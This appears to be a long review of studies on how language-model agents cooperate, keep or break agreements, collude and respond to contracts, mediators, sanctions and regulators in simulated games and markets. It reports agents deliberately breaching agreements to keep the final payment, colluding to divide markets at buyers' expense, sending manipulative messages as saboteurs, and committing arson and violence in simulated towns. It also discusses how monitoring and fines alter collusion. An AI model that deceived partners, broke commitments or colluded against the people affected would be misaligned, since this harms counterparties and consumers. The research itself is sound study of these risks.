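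Contracts outperform mediators overall almost entirely because of the public goods game. In the trust game, mediators did slightly better than contracts, and repetition did best. The second player in that game gains 10 points by keeping the returns, so a contract needs a much larger penalty than in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude's proposed contracts made cooperation stable in 83 percent of cases, while those of the other models did so in only 50 to 67 percent.

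Tewolde and colleagues also tested a stag hunt as a separate check, and contracts were of little use there too. In this game, a player does best by cooperating if it expects its partner to cooperate, so the two only need to coordinate. Average payoffs, out of a maximum of 5, were 3.7 with no added mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediators and 4.9 or higher with reputation. For GPT-4o and Qwen, contracts barely changed the result. Reputation had been the least effective mechanism in the social dilemmas, but it worked best in this game, where the agents needed reassurance rather than a new incentive.

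### When better-scoring models spread

The averages above assume that an agent is equally likely to meet any of the six models. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users repeatedly switching to models that earned more. They used replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which successful strategies become more common.

The population starts with equal shares of the six models. At each step, the program calculates each model's average payoff against the current population, multiplies the model's share by *e* raised to 0.1 times that payoff, and rescales the shares to sum to 100 percent. After 1,000 steps, the gain from cooperation had changed as follows.

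| Addition to the game | Equal shares of models, % of gain | After 1,000 steps, % of gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediators | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

Without an added mechanism such as a contract or mediator, cooperators score less and their share shrinks. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o averaged 0.72 points and Claude averaged 1.28, partly by defecting against partners that cooperated. As GPT-4o's share shrinks, the other models run out of cooperators to exploit, and everyone's payoff falls towards 1.

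Mediators reverse this. In the same game, GPT-4o often failed to delegate to the mediator and averaged 1.31 points, while Claude averaged 2.08. As models that don't delegate become rarer, those that do are paired with each other more often and earn more. When the game is repeated, a model that defects early can lose its partner's later cooperation. With contracts, a model can earn less by refusing a useful agreement or by breaking one and being penalized.

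Models could exploit each other under contracts too, at least at first. In the public goods game, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 that each player earns when everyone contributes. Claude averaged 0.85, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. In one set of runs, Qwen fell from second most successful model to second from last because it did much worse once the population had changed.

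This simulated selection changes how common each model is, not how cooperative it is, so it can produce near-complete cooperation only if the starting population already includes models that use the rule well. The payoffs come from just three runs of each match-up.

### What the theorem leaves open

In theory, there was no reason to expect such large differences between the four approaches, because Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of them can support full cooperation. If a game has an equilibrium that leaves every player worse off than some other outcome would, adding contracts or mediators creates a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which players receive the payoffs of the better outcome. The same holds for repetition and for reputation with a complete record, provided the game is likely enough to continue.

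In the proof for contracts, all players propose the same agreement, under which anyone who cooperates collects a large payment from each of the others. They approve only that agreement, sign it and cooperate. If another proposal wins, they refuse it and defect. No player can gain by acting differently if the others follow this plan.

Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four approaches. If everyone else refuses every contract and defects, an agent can't gain by acting differently, because its signature has no effect unless the others sign too. The theorem therefore doesn't establish which equilibrium agents will reach.

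Christoffersen and his co-authors could rule out bad equilibria because one agent made an offer and the others responded to it. With two players, the responder knows that accepting a profitable offer will bring it into force. In CoopEval, each agent votes and signs at the same time as the others, so it has to guess what they will do.

The experiments suggest that agents cooperate more when they have less need to predict what others will do. The models' proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did, in 94 percent of cases in the public goods game and 81 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. Under such a contract, an agent can choose well without predicting the others' choices. Delegating to a mediator benefits an agent only if others delegate too, and GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate.

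Reputation requires the most guesswork, because an agent has to judge a partner from its history and expect future partners to judge the agent's own history sensibly. The models did this badly. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Longer histories made the problem worse, although in theory they should help agents distinguish a defector from an agent that was punishing one.

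Not every agent had to design a good rule, because the vote could filter out poor designs, such as a mediator that cooperates for a lone delegator. In most games, at least one proposal won approval from all the players between 70 and 90 percent of the time, and players signed the winning contract even more reliably.

### Agreements that nobody enforces

CoopEval's program detects every action and collects every payment at no cost. If it detected only a fraction *d* of defections in the prisoner's dilemma, a defector would expect to pay *dp* instead of *p*, and cooperation would be the better choice only when *dp* was greater than 1. With a payment of 2, the contract would work only if the program detected more than half of all defections. If enforcement cost each player 1 point or more, it would cancel the gain from cooperating.

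*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and two co-authors, 2026) studied contracts that agents were free to break. A customer and a catering supplier had an agreement to alternate payments and deliveries over 11 weeks. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which are newer than the models in CoopEval, played one side against a programmed partner that kept to the agreement as long as they did.

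The models broke the agreement first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol, playing the customer, had the highest rate. It typically withheld the final payment once all the food had arrived, when the supplier had no deliveries left to stop. It gained modestly, averaging 366 points compared with 344 for a programmed customer that honoured its agreements.

The models broke agreements about as often when a supplier could almost certainly meet the terms as when it had little better than an even chance, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. Judging by the models' written reasoning, about 94 percent of customers' breaches were deliberate, compared with 56 percent of suppliers'.

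Breaches fell to between 3 and 13 percent of games when the prompts told the models not to break the agreement first, or that they would deal with the same partner again. Under these prompts, suppliers earned substantially less than the programmed supplier that complied. A declared rule can therefore restrain these models if the prompt stresses it, but agreeing to terms was not enough on its own. No game had enforcement, so the study does not measure how much enforcement would have added.

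*Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that mediators may act strategically themselves, citing economists' work on auctioneers who exploit the information they receive. CoopEval's mediators could not do this because each was only a published list of actions that the program carried out.

CoopEval's agents could also always pay what they owed. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates financial markets in which compensating another agent uses up some of the payer's capacity to do business. Raising the penalty to make up for poor detection would be harder in such a setting.

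### Agreements that leave something out

A contract for the prisoner's dilemma has to cover only two actions. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer game, in which two agents cross a board of red and blue squares. Each square costs a chip of its colour, and each agent starts with chips for only one colour. An agent can promise to pay for its partner's later moves, but the promise is not binding. Across six models, agents did not fulfil 32 percent of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips.

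Before moving, the agents could also negotiate a contract about which squares each would cover for the other. In one version, a language model turned the agreement into structured data, and the program transferred the chips automatically. These contracts raised the agents' combined score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum.

In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language. Before each move, a language model acting as judge read the negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered that move. On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both finished in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with the structured contract and 46 percent with the ordinary-language contract.

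The ordinary-language and structured contracts were about equally generous and equally incomplete. Each agent needed two chips from its partner, but the contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per agent, so the agents had to make further deals. They proposed about half as many of these under ordinary-language contracts as under structured ones. When they turned down a deal, they cited the existing contract 94 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent under structured contracts. The agents seem to have concluded from a partial agreement that they needed nothing more, which left them worse off than having no agreement.

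The structured contracts also divided the gains unevenly, though not as Christoffersen and his co-authors' theory would predict. On boards where only one agent could finish alone, the weaker agent's average score rose by 68 percent, while the stronger agent's score did not rise significantly. The stronger agent could have demanded something in return for its help, but the models often agreed to cover an equal number of squares each.

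Sajja and Zimmermann's agents also left gaps in their contracts. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations but included no terms for events such as food spoiling or prices rising. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of the nine model pairings negotiated contracts expected to benefit both sides. Customers in that setting could see that a delivery had fallen short but not whether the cause was spoilage or a deliberate breach, so even a perfect enforcer with the same information could have penalised a supplier for bad luck.

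## A marketplace in which contracts and sanctions reduced trade

Contracts recovered most of the gain from cooperation in CoopEval's small games, but in a larger simulated market they left agents slightly worse off than having no contracts. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) added seven rules, one at a time, to a market whose agents could already talk and remember each other's conduct. Contracts cut the number of trades by 78 percent. Sanctions cut agents' earnings by 43 percent, while a mediator raised them by 29 percent.

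### Trade without money

The market has 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, and lasts 200 rounds. Each agent can produce only one of three goods and loses 1 unit of utility per item produced. It gains 3 units from consuming an item of either of the other goods and nothing from consuming its own. A one-for-one swap therefore leaves each side 2 units better off after subtracting the utility lost in production. A fifth of any stock spoils each round, and the program rounds the remainder down, so a single leftover item disappears.

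One agent proposes a swap, and the other accepts, rejects or defects by taking the goods and delivering nothing. The prompts tell agents that they have no obligation to cooperate and should care only about their own utility. Each agent has seven to nine trading partners, can see their past behavior, and can warn the whole market about a defector.

Four programmed defectors, which never deliver, join the market in round 51. Their number rises to eight in round 101 and 16 in round 151. Ng and Shen call the original 18 agents honest, though those agents can also defect.

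Their main measure is the honest agents' average utility, added up over all rounds. They counted a market as broken if this total fell to zero or below. That never happened, so there was no collapse for any rule to reverse. They ran each condition once.

| Added rule | Utility, rounds 1–50 | Utility, rounds 151–200 | Total | Change from baseline, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 | +29 |
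| Choice of trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 | +12 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 | +7 |
| None (baseline) | 318 | 283 | 1,209 | – |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 | −7 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 | −9 |
| Complaints court | 206 | 189 | 852 | −30 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 | −43 |

Each market was run only once, so the smaller differences may be chance. Ng and Shen later replaced the programmed defectors in the mediator market with language models told to sabotage it. The first version of these saboteurs raised honest agents' utility by 14 percent. Ng and Shen suggest that the saboteurs gave the others more chances to trade, but the result could also reflect variation between runs. The losses under sanctions and the court are much larger, and both appeared in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed defector arrived.

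### Sanctions and a complaints court

Under costly sanctions, an agent could give up 1 unit of utility to take 3 from any other agent, the same ratio that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used. The target did not learn who had punished it, but the program announced the sanction to everyone.

Ng and Shen blame the poor result on free-riding, with each agent leaving others to pay for punishment. That could explain why sanctions failed to help, but it can't explain why agents did so much worse than in the baseline, because an unused sanction takes nothing from anyone. Either agents punished each other a lot, or the threat of punishment changed how they traded.

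Heavy punishment could account for the loss. Each unit spent on a sanction destroys 4 in total. In the first 50 rounds, the average agent earned 129 less than in the baseline. If trade had otherwise matched the baseline, each agent would have had to spend about 0.65 per round on sanctions to lose that much, or a tenth of what agents earned in the baseline. Ng and Shen don't report the number of sanctions, so heavy punishment remains only a possible explanation.

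In the court version, an agent paid 1 to file a complaint, which an adjudicator checked against a public record of trades. A guilty defendant paid 5, of which the victim received 3. An agent that filed a false or invalid complaint lost its fee and paid another 2.

Ng and Shen argue that the fee and the risk of a fine discouraged complaints. A successful complaint earns the victim 2 after the fee and a failed one loses 3, so filing pays if the chance of success is above 60 percent. With a public record of trades, a real victim should usually have had a better chance than that. Agents may still have been too cautious, but as with sanctions, an unused court can't lower anyone's earnings. Frequent complaints could have lowered them, because each complaint destroyed 3 units of utility whether it succeeded or failed.

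### Contracts that displaced ordinary trade

Two agents could also sign a contract specifying what each would deliver. An agent that broke the contract paid the other agent 6, twice the value of one item. Agents could still trade without a contract.

Agents made 2,717 trades in this version, compared with 12,563 in the baseline. Of 4,817 proposed contracts, agents rejected 723 and let 725 expire. Another 3,330 reached the delivery stage, and agents breached 708 of those, or 21 percent.

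Ng and Shen suggest that the penalty put agents off signing contracts, especially since they could trade directly. But even if agents had signed and honoured every proposed contract, they would have made only 38 percent as many trades through contracts as the baseline made in total. Agents also seem to have largely stopped trading directly, which fear of penalties doesn't explain, because direct trades carried none. Agents fulfilled 2,622 contracts, and if the 2,717 trades include those, only 95 trades were direct.

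The extra steps are a more plausible cause. An agent had to propose a contract, wait for its partner to review and sign it, and then deliver, which took more calls to the language model than an ordinary trade. Wyse and colleagues mention economists' speculation that AI agents could dramatically reduce the cost of making agreements, but here the formal procedure increased that cost. To test this explanation, Ng and Shen would have needed a version with the same penalty and fewer steps.

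They also suggest that breaches made agents less willing to sign contracts again. They do not report how the number of contracts changed over time, but honest agents' utility under contracts rose from 271 in the first 50 rounds to 287 in the last 50, so any loss of trust did not steadily reduce earnings.

The size of the penalty may explain some of the breaches. An agent that withholds an item can gain at most 3 by swapping it with someone else, so a penalty of 6 is ample for a one-item contract. But the penalty was also 6 for a three-item contract, which an agent could gain up to 9 by breaching. Some agents may also have promised goods they didn't have. Ng and Shen do not separate deliberate breaches from cases where the agent couldn't deliver, or breaches by honest agents from breaches by programmed defectors.

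### A mediator that guarantees delivery

The mediator was part of the program and charged nothing. Before the first round, agents proposed and voted on its rules for handling trades. If both sides delegated a trade to it, neither could defect. If only one side delegated, the mediator followed a separate rule, such as cancelling the trade.

Agents used the mediator for 57.8 percent of trades. Ng and Shen report no defection in the remaining 42.2 percent. They suggest that the mediator discouraged defection even in direct trades because an agent that did not trust its partner could insist on a guaranteed trade through the mediator instead.

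That idea cannot be tested with these data because Ng and Shen give no defection rate for the baseline, where direct trades may have been just as safe. Agents may also have traded directly only with partners they trusted and used the mediator for the rest. The prompt encouraged this by calling delegation the "strongest tool against defection" and advising agents to use it with anyone who had defected before. Since the programmed defectors never deliver, a rate of zero is possible only if no one traded directly with them or the figure excludes those trades.

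Honest agents in the mediator market also did well against more capable saboteurs. The most effective version sent 1,099 private messages designed to make honest partners distrust each other, such as a claim that one partner was saving its best offers for someone else, and made 766 trade offers as bait. Honest agents' utility fell by 13 percent to 1,350, still above the baseline's 1,209. But the baseline faced only the simpler, programmed defectors, so this comparison doesn't show how much the mediator protected honest agents from the more capable saboteurs.

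Ng and Shen conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it. *Guardrails Between Agents* agrees, but adds that a mediator protects agents only while it is honest. However, honest agents earned slightly more under the automatic regulator than in the baseline, even though it punished defection after the fact, by warning, fining and eventually suspending agents that defected often. Agents had to pay for sanctions and complaints, but not to use the regulator. The results of enforcement may therefore depend on who pays for it as well as when it happens.

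### Fewer trades and welfare

Trades fell by 78 percent, but honest agents' utility fell by only 7 percent, and in the last 50 rounds they earned about the same with contracts as without them. The mediator market had fewer trades than the baseline (8,330 compared with 12,563) but much higher utility. These figures show that trade volume is a poor measure of welfare here, although Ng and Shen write that it correlates with utility.

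One reason is that trades vary in size. A swap of one item for one item creates 4 units of utility across both sides. The honest agents' total utility divided by the number of trades was about 1.7 in the baseline, 3.4 with the mediator and 7.5 with contracts. Trades under contract therefore probably involved more goods. Many baseline trades may have been with defectors or involved goods that later spoiled.

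Compensation could also have raised the figure for contracts. If programmed defectors committed all 708 breaches and paid the penalty each time, honest agents would have received 4,248 units, about a fifth of their total utility. Even without that money, the figure would be about 5.9 per trade. Contracts greatly reduced the number of trades, to the lowest of any condition, but the evidence that they reduced welfare is weak. The evidence is stronger for sanctions and the court, because agents in those two markets traded more often than agents under contracts but earned less.

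### Why contracts did better in small games

Contracts had much more room to improve outcomes in the CoopEval games, where agents mostly defected without them, than in the marketplace. In the marketplace baseline, the average agent already earned about 6.4 per round before the programmed defectors joined, equivalent to more than three fair one-for-one swaps.

Defection was also less tempting in the marketplace than in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where a defector gains immediately and never meets its partner again. In the marketplace, a defector keeps an item that it can't use and may not be able to trade before it spoils. It also risks losing future swaps worth 2 each, because its partner will remember the defection.

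CoopEval's agents chose one contract for a single, simple decision, and the program then collected every payment. In the marketplace, agents had to negotiate a new contract for each exchange, estimate what they could deliver and then deliver it. Tewolde and colleagues had warned that contracts might be too complicated for weaker models, particularly in more complex dilemmas.

Enforcement can still help when trust is high. In *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) had people act as employers and workers, and varied how much the employers trusted the workers at the start. Making wage promises binding and letting employers track workers' past performance produced large gains when trust was high and little or no gain when it was low. Without binding promises, employers paid very low wages, and even workers inclined to return a favour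 made little effort. Enforcement solved this problem, which trust alone could not. The marketplace agents, by contrast, could already track their partners and were trading well.

### When enforcement costs more than it saves

The amount of misconduct limits how much enforcement can help. When an agent defects on a one-for-one swap, the market loses at most the 3 units that the victim would have gained from the missing item. If a fraction *d* of swaps end this way, perfect enforcement adds no more than 3*d* units per swap. At a defection rate of 5 percent, that is 0.15 units, so even small losses from fees, fines or missed trades would cancel the benefit.

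Much larger experiments with people show the same problem. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 7,100 people in 360 conditions, paired so that the two games in each pair differed only in whether players could punish each other. In the main set of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had, but the share of the possible gain from cooperation that groups earned fell from 71 to 63 percent. The effect on welfare ranged from a 44 percent loss to a 43 percent improvement, depending on the game, and the best predictor of the effect was whether players could communicate.

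Even in theory, the most cooperative outcome need not be the best one. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) modelled an institution that could take 3 from a defector for every 1 it spent. Total welfare, after subtracting the cost of punishment, peaked when about 80 percent of players cooperated. Beyond that point, heavier punishment produced more cooperation but lower welfare.

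Newer language models can also lose more from fines than they gain from them. In *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), agents contribute to a shared project, and a leader can fine them. Contributions fell when one free rider offered the leader payments. More punishment did not reliably protect the group, and the fines added to its losses.

Partial enforcement can be worse than very little enforcement. In *More Order with Less Law*, Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) had people decide whether to enter a contract that the other party might break. When a breach had a 50 percent chance of being penalised, entering was profitable on average even with a dishonest partner, so people had little reason to be careful. Randomly matched partners broke about two thirds of these contracts. When the chance was cut to 10 percent, the same groups entered far fewer contracts. They honoured two of seven in the first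 round under the new rule and eight of twelve in the sixth. The marketplace contracts may also have given agents little reason to be careful, since the victim of a breach received 6 even if it had been promised a single item worth 3.

Some losses from enforcement may be temporary. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports a human experiment in which groups that could punish earned less in the early rounds, but their earnings then rose steadily. In Ng and Shen's market, honest agents' utility under sanctions did not recover. It fell from 189 in the first 50 rounds to 175 in the next 50, then to 161 and 160, although the arrival of more defectors would also have lowered it.

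## A ban on collusion, written down and enforced

Agents that cooperate in a shared fishery or a public goods game can all gain without anyone outside the game losing. But sellers can also cooperate at their customers' expense by producing less and charging more, and a rule may aim to stop them. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulated market with no rule, a written ban on collusion, and rules that a program enforced. The written ban made little difference. Enforcement cut severe collusion from 50 to 5.6 percent of runs, but the enforced version also gave the agents much more information.

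### Competing and colluding firms

In a Cournot market, each firm chooses how much to produce, and total output determines the price. Suppose two firms make the same good at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output. A firm that produces *x* while its rival produces *y* earns

(90 − *x* − *y*) × *x*

Its profit is highest when *x* is (90 − *y*)/2. In the Nash equilibrium, both firms choose their output this way, so each produces 30, the price is 40 and each earns 900.

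If the firms maximise their joint profit instead, each produces 22.5, the price rises to 55 and each earns 1,012.5. But if one firm cheats by producing 33.75, it earns about 1,139 and the other earns about 759. The firms therefore face a social dilemma. In a single round, we expect them to compete, but over many rounds each may limit its output for fear that the other will retaliate.

When the firms solve this dilemma, consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they actually pay, falls from 1,800 to 1,012.5. Buyers lose 787.5 per round and the two firms together gain 225, so more cooperation makes the market as a whole worse off. Enforceable contracts, which raised cooperation in CoopEval, could make matters worse here by penalising any firm that left the cartel.

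Collusion earns each firm an extra 112.5 per round, so an expected fine above that amount removes the gain. If a regulator has a one-in-four chance of catching the firms, the fine must exceed 450. A fine of 35 percent of a colluding firm's profit, or about 354, would be enough only if the chance of detection were above 32 percent.

### Dividing a market with two goods

Firms that sell several goods can also collude by dividing the market among themselves. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) studied two firms selling two goods, where the price of each good was 100 minus half its total output. In its main setting, the first firm could make good A for 40 and good B for 50, and the second firm had the opposite costs.

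If these firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other. If they divide the market perfectly, each makes 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other. The price of both goods rises from about 63 to 70, and each firm's profit rises from 1,444 to 1,800. Buyers lose a third of their surplus, but the combined surplus of buyers and firms falls by only about 3 percent, because each good now comes only from the firm that makes it more cheaply.

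The agents could not communicate. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, and their prompts did not mention collusion. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up with one good to itself, and consumer surplus was 73 percent of its competitive level. Lin and colleagues report that firms never returned to a good they had abandoned. They suggest that the agents expected retaliation, because under perfect division a firm could have gained 200 in the first round by returning.

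### From a written ban to fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated this experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They paired each model with itself and with each of the others, which made six pairings. Each pairing played 15 runs under each of three regimes, for 90 runs per regime:

- With no rule, the agents only had instructions to maximise long-run profit.
- With the written ban, every prompt also prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. It warned that a regulator might monitor the firms, but nothing happened to those that broke the ban.
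- With enforcement, a program monitored the market for signs of collusion. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, with a minimum fine of $200. Persistent offenders could be suspended. Firms that stopped dividing the market could earn credits to reduce their fines and return to good standing.

The written ban only states a rule, while the enforced regime relies mainly on deterrence. The program changed the quantities firms chose only when it suspended a firm, which happened 12 times. It also issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. It took action in 81 of the 90 runs, so for most pairs, reading the rules was not enough to avoid enforcement.

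### How the runs were scored

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured market division by concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a good, which is 0.5 if two firms sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two goods, divided by its average output. It is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts of both and 1 if it makes only one.

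They then calculated how far each measure exceeded its value under competition, as a fraction of that value. Under competition, concentration is about 0.54 and specialisation about 0.27. Perfect division raises both to 1, giving an excess of 0.86 for concentration and 2.67 for specialisation.

Each run received a collusion tier from 0 to 4. Tier 0 means that neither measure exceeded its competitive value, and tier 1 covers any excess smaller than those in the table. A run reached tier 2, 3 or 4 if it met any one of the conditions in that tier's row.

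| Tier | Excess concentration | Excess specialisation | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, moderate | Above 0.15 | Above 0.25 | – |
| 3, strong | Above 0.50 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.30 and 0.50 |
| 4, severe | Above 0.80 | Above 1.50 | Above 0.50 and 1.00 |

### The ban and enforcement compared

| Outcome | No rule | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
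| Strong or severe collusion, % of runs | 71.1 | 68.9 | 24.4 |
| Severe collusion, % of runs | 50.0 | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Excess specialisation, more specialised firm | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |

Most runs reached strong or severe collusion without a rule, but most stayed below that level with enforcement, so by that threshold enforcement reversed the original finding. The written ban did not reverse it. Severe collusion occurred in 40 runs with the ban and 45 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

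The average tier for each pairing shows the same pattern:

| Pairing | No rule | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok with Grok | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT with GPT | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini with Gemini | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT with Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini with Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok with GPT | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Enforcement lowered the average tier in all six pairings, compared with either alternative. If it had no effect, all six would move in the same direction only about 3 percent of the time (*p* = .031). The written ban lowered the tier in four pairings and raised it in two. Its average effect was small, which may be because Grok improved while GPT got worse, but each of these figures comes from 15 runs per regime.

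Pairing different models did not reduce collusion either. Without a rule, mixed pairs averaged 3.22 and same-model pairs averaged 2.98. This result may not carry over to other markets, because *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites other research in which agents colluded less when they differed.

### Collusion that the tiers can miss

The tiers measure how firms divide a market, which is only indirect evidence of collusion. A firm might specialise too much because it explored its options badly, without any understanding with its rival. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* instead tests whether firms punish a rival that stops colluding, since such punishment keeps a cartel together.

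Firms can also collude without specialising. If each firm makes 30 units of each good, both prices are 70, as under perfect division, and each firm earns 1,500, more than the 1,444 it would earn by competing. Yet the run would score tier 0, because each firm makes equal amounts of both goods and accounts for half the sales of each. The program might still have detected this arrangement, because it also checked for firms that kept their quantities close together.

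This matters because the program advised firms seeking to return to good standing to "diversify across commodities". They could follow that advice and improve their scores without lowering prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report profits but not prices or consumer surplus, so the benefit to buyers is uncertain.

The profits suggest that collusion without a rule was less lucrative than the tiers imply. The two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run with no rule, 76,711 with the written ban and 66,815 with enforcement. Competing firms would together earn about 2,889 per round. Runs lasted at least 25 rounds, since one published notice comes from round 25, so competing firms would have earned at least 72,222 per run. Firms with no rule therefore earned at most 11 percent more than competing firms would have, compared with 25 percent more under perfect division. Fines account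 for part of the fall in profits with enforcement, so the fall alone does not show that buyers paid less.

### Information or punishment

The enforced regime gave agents more information as well as the threat of penalties. Every round, each firm received a notice with its status, the other firm's status, the practices the program monitored and advice on how to recover. A firm under penalty also saw its fine rate and the total it had paid. The written ban stayed the same throughout the run and gave no feedback.

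The experiment never tested notices without fines, or fines without notices. The results therefore show that the whole package worked better than this written ban, but not how much of the improvement came from information and how much from punishment. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also used preliminary runs to choose enforcement settings that reduced severe collusion, but tested only one wording of the ban.

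The notices may have mattered even when firms paid nothing. In round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm read that it faced a penalty of 100 percent of its profits, although it was last fined in round 11. A firm that actually pays 100 percent keeps nothing however much it earns, so its main reason to change is to regain good standing, and the notice explains how. The program also kept a tamper-evident record of its actions, but a record that nobody acts on would not cost a colluding firm anything.

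*Guardrails Between Agents* suggests that a sanction may not change a language model's behaviour unless it changes the prompt. Even an unannounced fine can change the prompt if it lowers the profits the agent sees. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) compares six regimes that differ in what agents know about a rule and how it is enforced. It counts attempted violations separately from those that take effect, which helps distinguish agents that comply from agents the system blocks.

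Two studies tested warnings and fines separately in a different market, a game in which two firms set prices rather than quantities. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1, and *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) used a small DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. In the table, 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. Garra's figures are based on prices and the other study's on profits.

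| Version | Garra | *Collusion Risks* |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Told that a regulator is monitoring the market | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Fines | 0.08 | 0.39 |

In Garra's experiment, the warning alone more than halved the excess in prices. Fines nearly eliminated it, even though the agents did not know about them and saw only their reduced profits. These results come from seven runs per version, with a prompt that stressed protecting profits. With another prompt that stressed experimenting with lower prices, average prices were below the competitive level even without any rule.

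In the other study, fines made little difference, probably because they were too small. Each firm could earn about 51 percent more at a monopoly price than by competing, but the language model that set the fines was instructed to keep them low, and they took only about 4 percent of profits. Garra's penalties grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. At a sustained monopoly price, his formula would take about 16 of the 34 units of profit a firm earned each round, leaving it about 17, less than the 22 it could earn by competing.

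*Collusion Risks* also tested a written instruction to avoid collusion. With the instruction, the small model raised its average price from 1.67 to 1.90 and its profits fell, so both buyers and sellers were worse off. The instruction worked on GPT-5.4, whose profits fell from 20 percent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to the competitive level. Its average price was 1.474, compared with a competitive price of 1.473. This happened without a fine, so the written ban in the Cournot market may have failed because of the models or the wording rather than because agents ignore any rule that nobody enforces.

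## A town in which crimes are ignored, punished or blocked

A town that outlaws crimes but doesn't punish them resembles the Cournot market with its written ban on collusion. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns where language-model agents could punch each other, steal and burn down buildings, although their prompts called these acts crimes. The number of crimes ranged from none to 683, depending on the model. Another team then rebuilt the town and compared ignoring, punishing and blocking crimes. Blocking stopped every crime, while punishment did not lower the total. But agents in these towns died mainly from running out of energy, which no rule against crime could prevent.

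### Five towns without punishment

Each town had ten agents and more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Every town had the same ten roles, such as scientist or resource strategist, and agents could choose from more than 120 actions. They needed energy to stay alive and credits to recharge it. To earn credits, they presented their achievements to each other and voted on who deserved a grant.

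Agents could also propose laws at the town hall. A law took effect if 70 percent of agents approved it, and it could amend the constitution, move credits between agents or remove an agent permanently. Emergence World therefore had institutions, but crime had no consequences because a complaint filed at the police station led to nothing.

The bans were declared as rules, but their wording partly undercut them. The prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, then added that physical violence was criminal. The arson tool was described as only for characters driven to destruction, revenge or chaos, which an agent playing a role could read as an invitation to commit arson.

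The crime totals in the table come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account of the experiment. The other figures come from Akkil and colleagues' paper.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive after 15 days | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |

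A town's crime level did not predict whether its agents survived. The Gemini town had the most crimes and lost no agents. The GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes, but all its agents died within seven days because they didn't do what they needed to survive. The Grok town had roughly 46 crimes a day, the same rate as the Gemini town, but died out within about four days.

These figures describe one run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and chose a representative run, reporting that the numbers varied but the general outcome did not. The crime counts are less certain than the death counts. For the mixed town, the paper's breakdown by agent shows 237 crimes, while the company's count is 352. The paper also gives one agent, Flora, 28 arsons in one passage and 56 in another.

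Fortune (2026) reported that Claude's town was the only one to keep both order and its whole population. This compares models under one set of rules, so it doesn't show what enforcement would have done in the other four towns.

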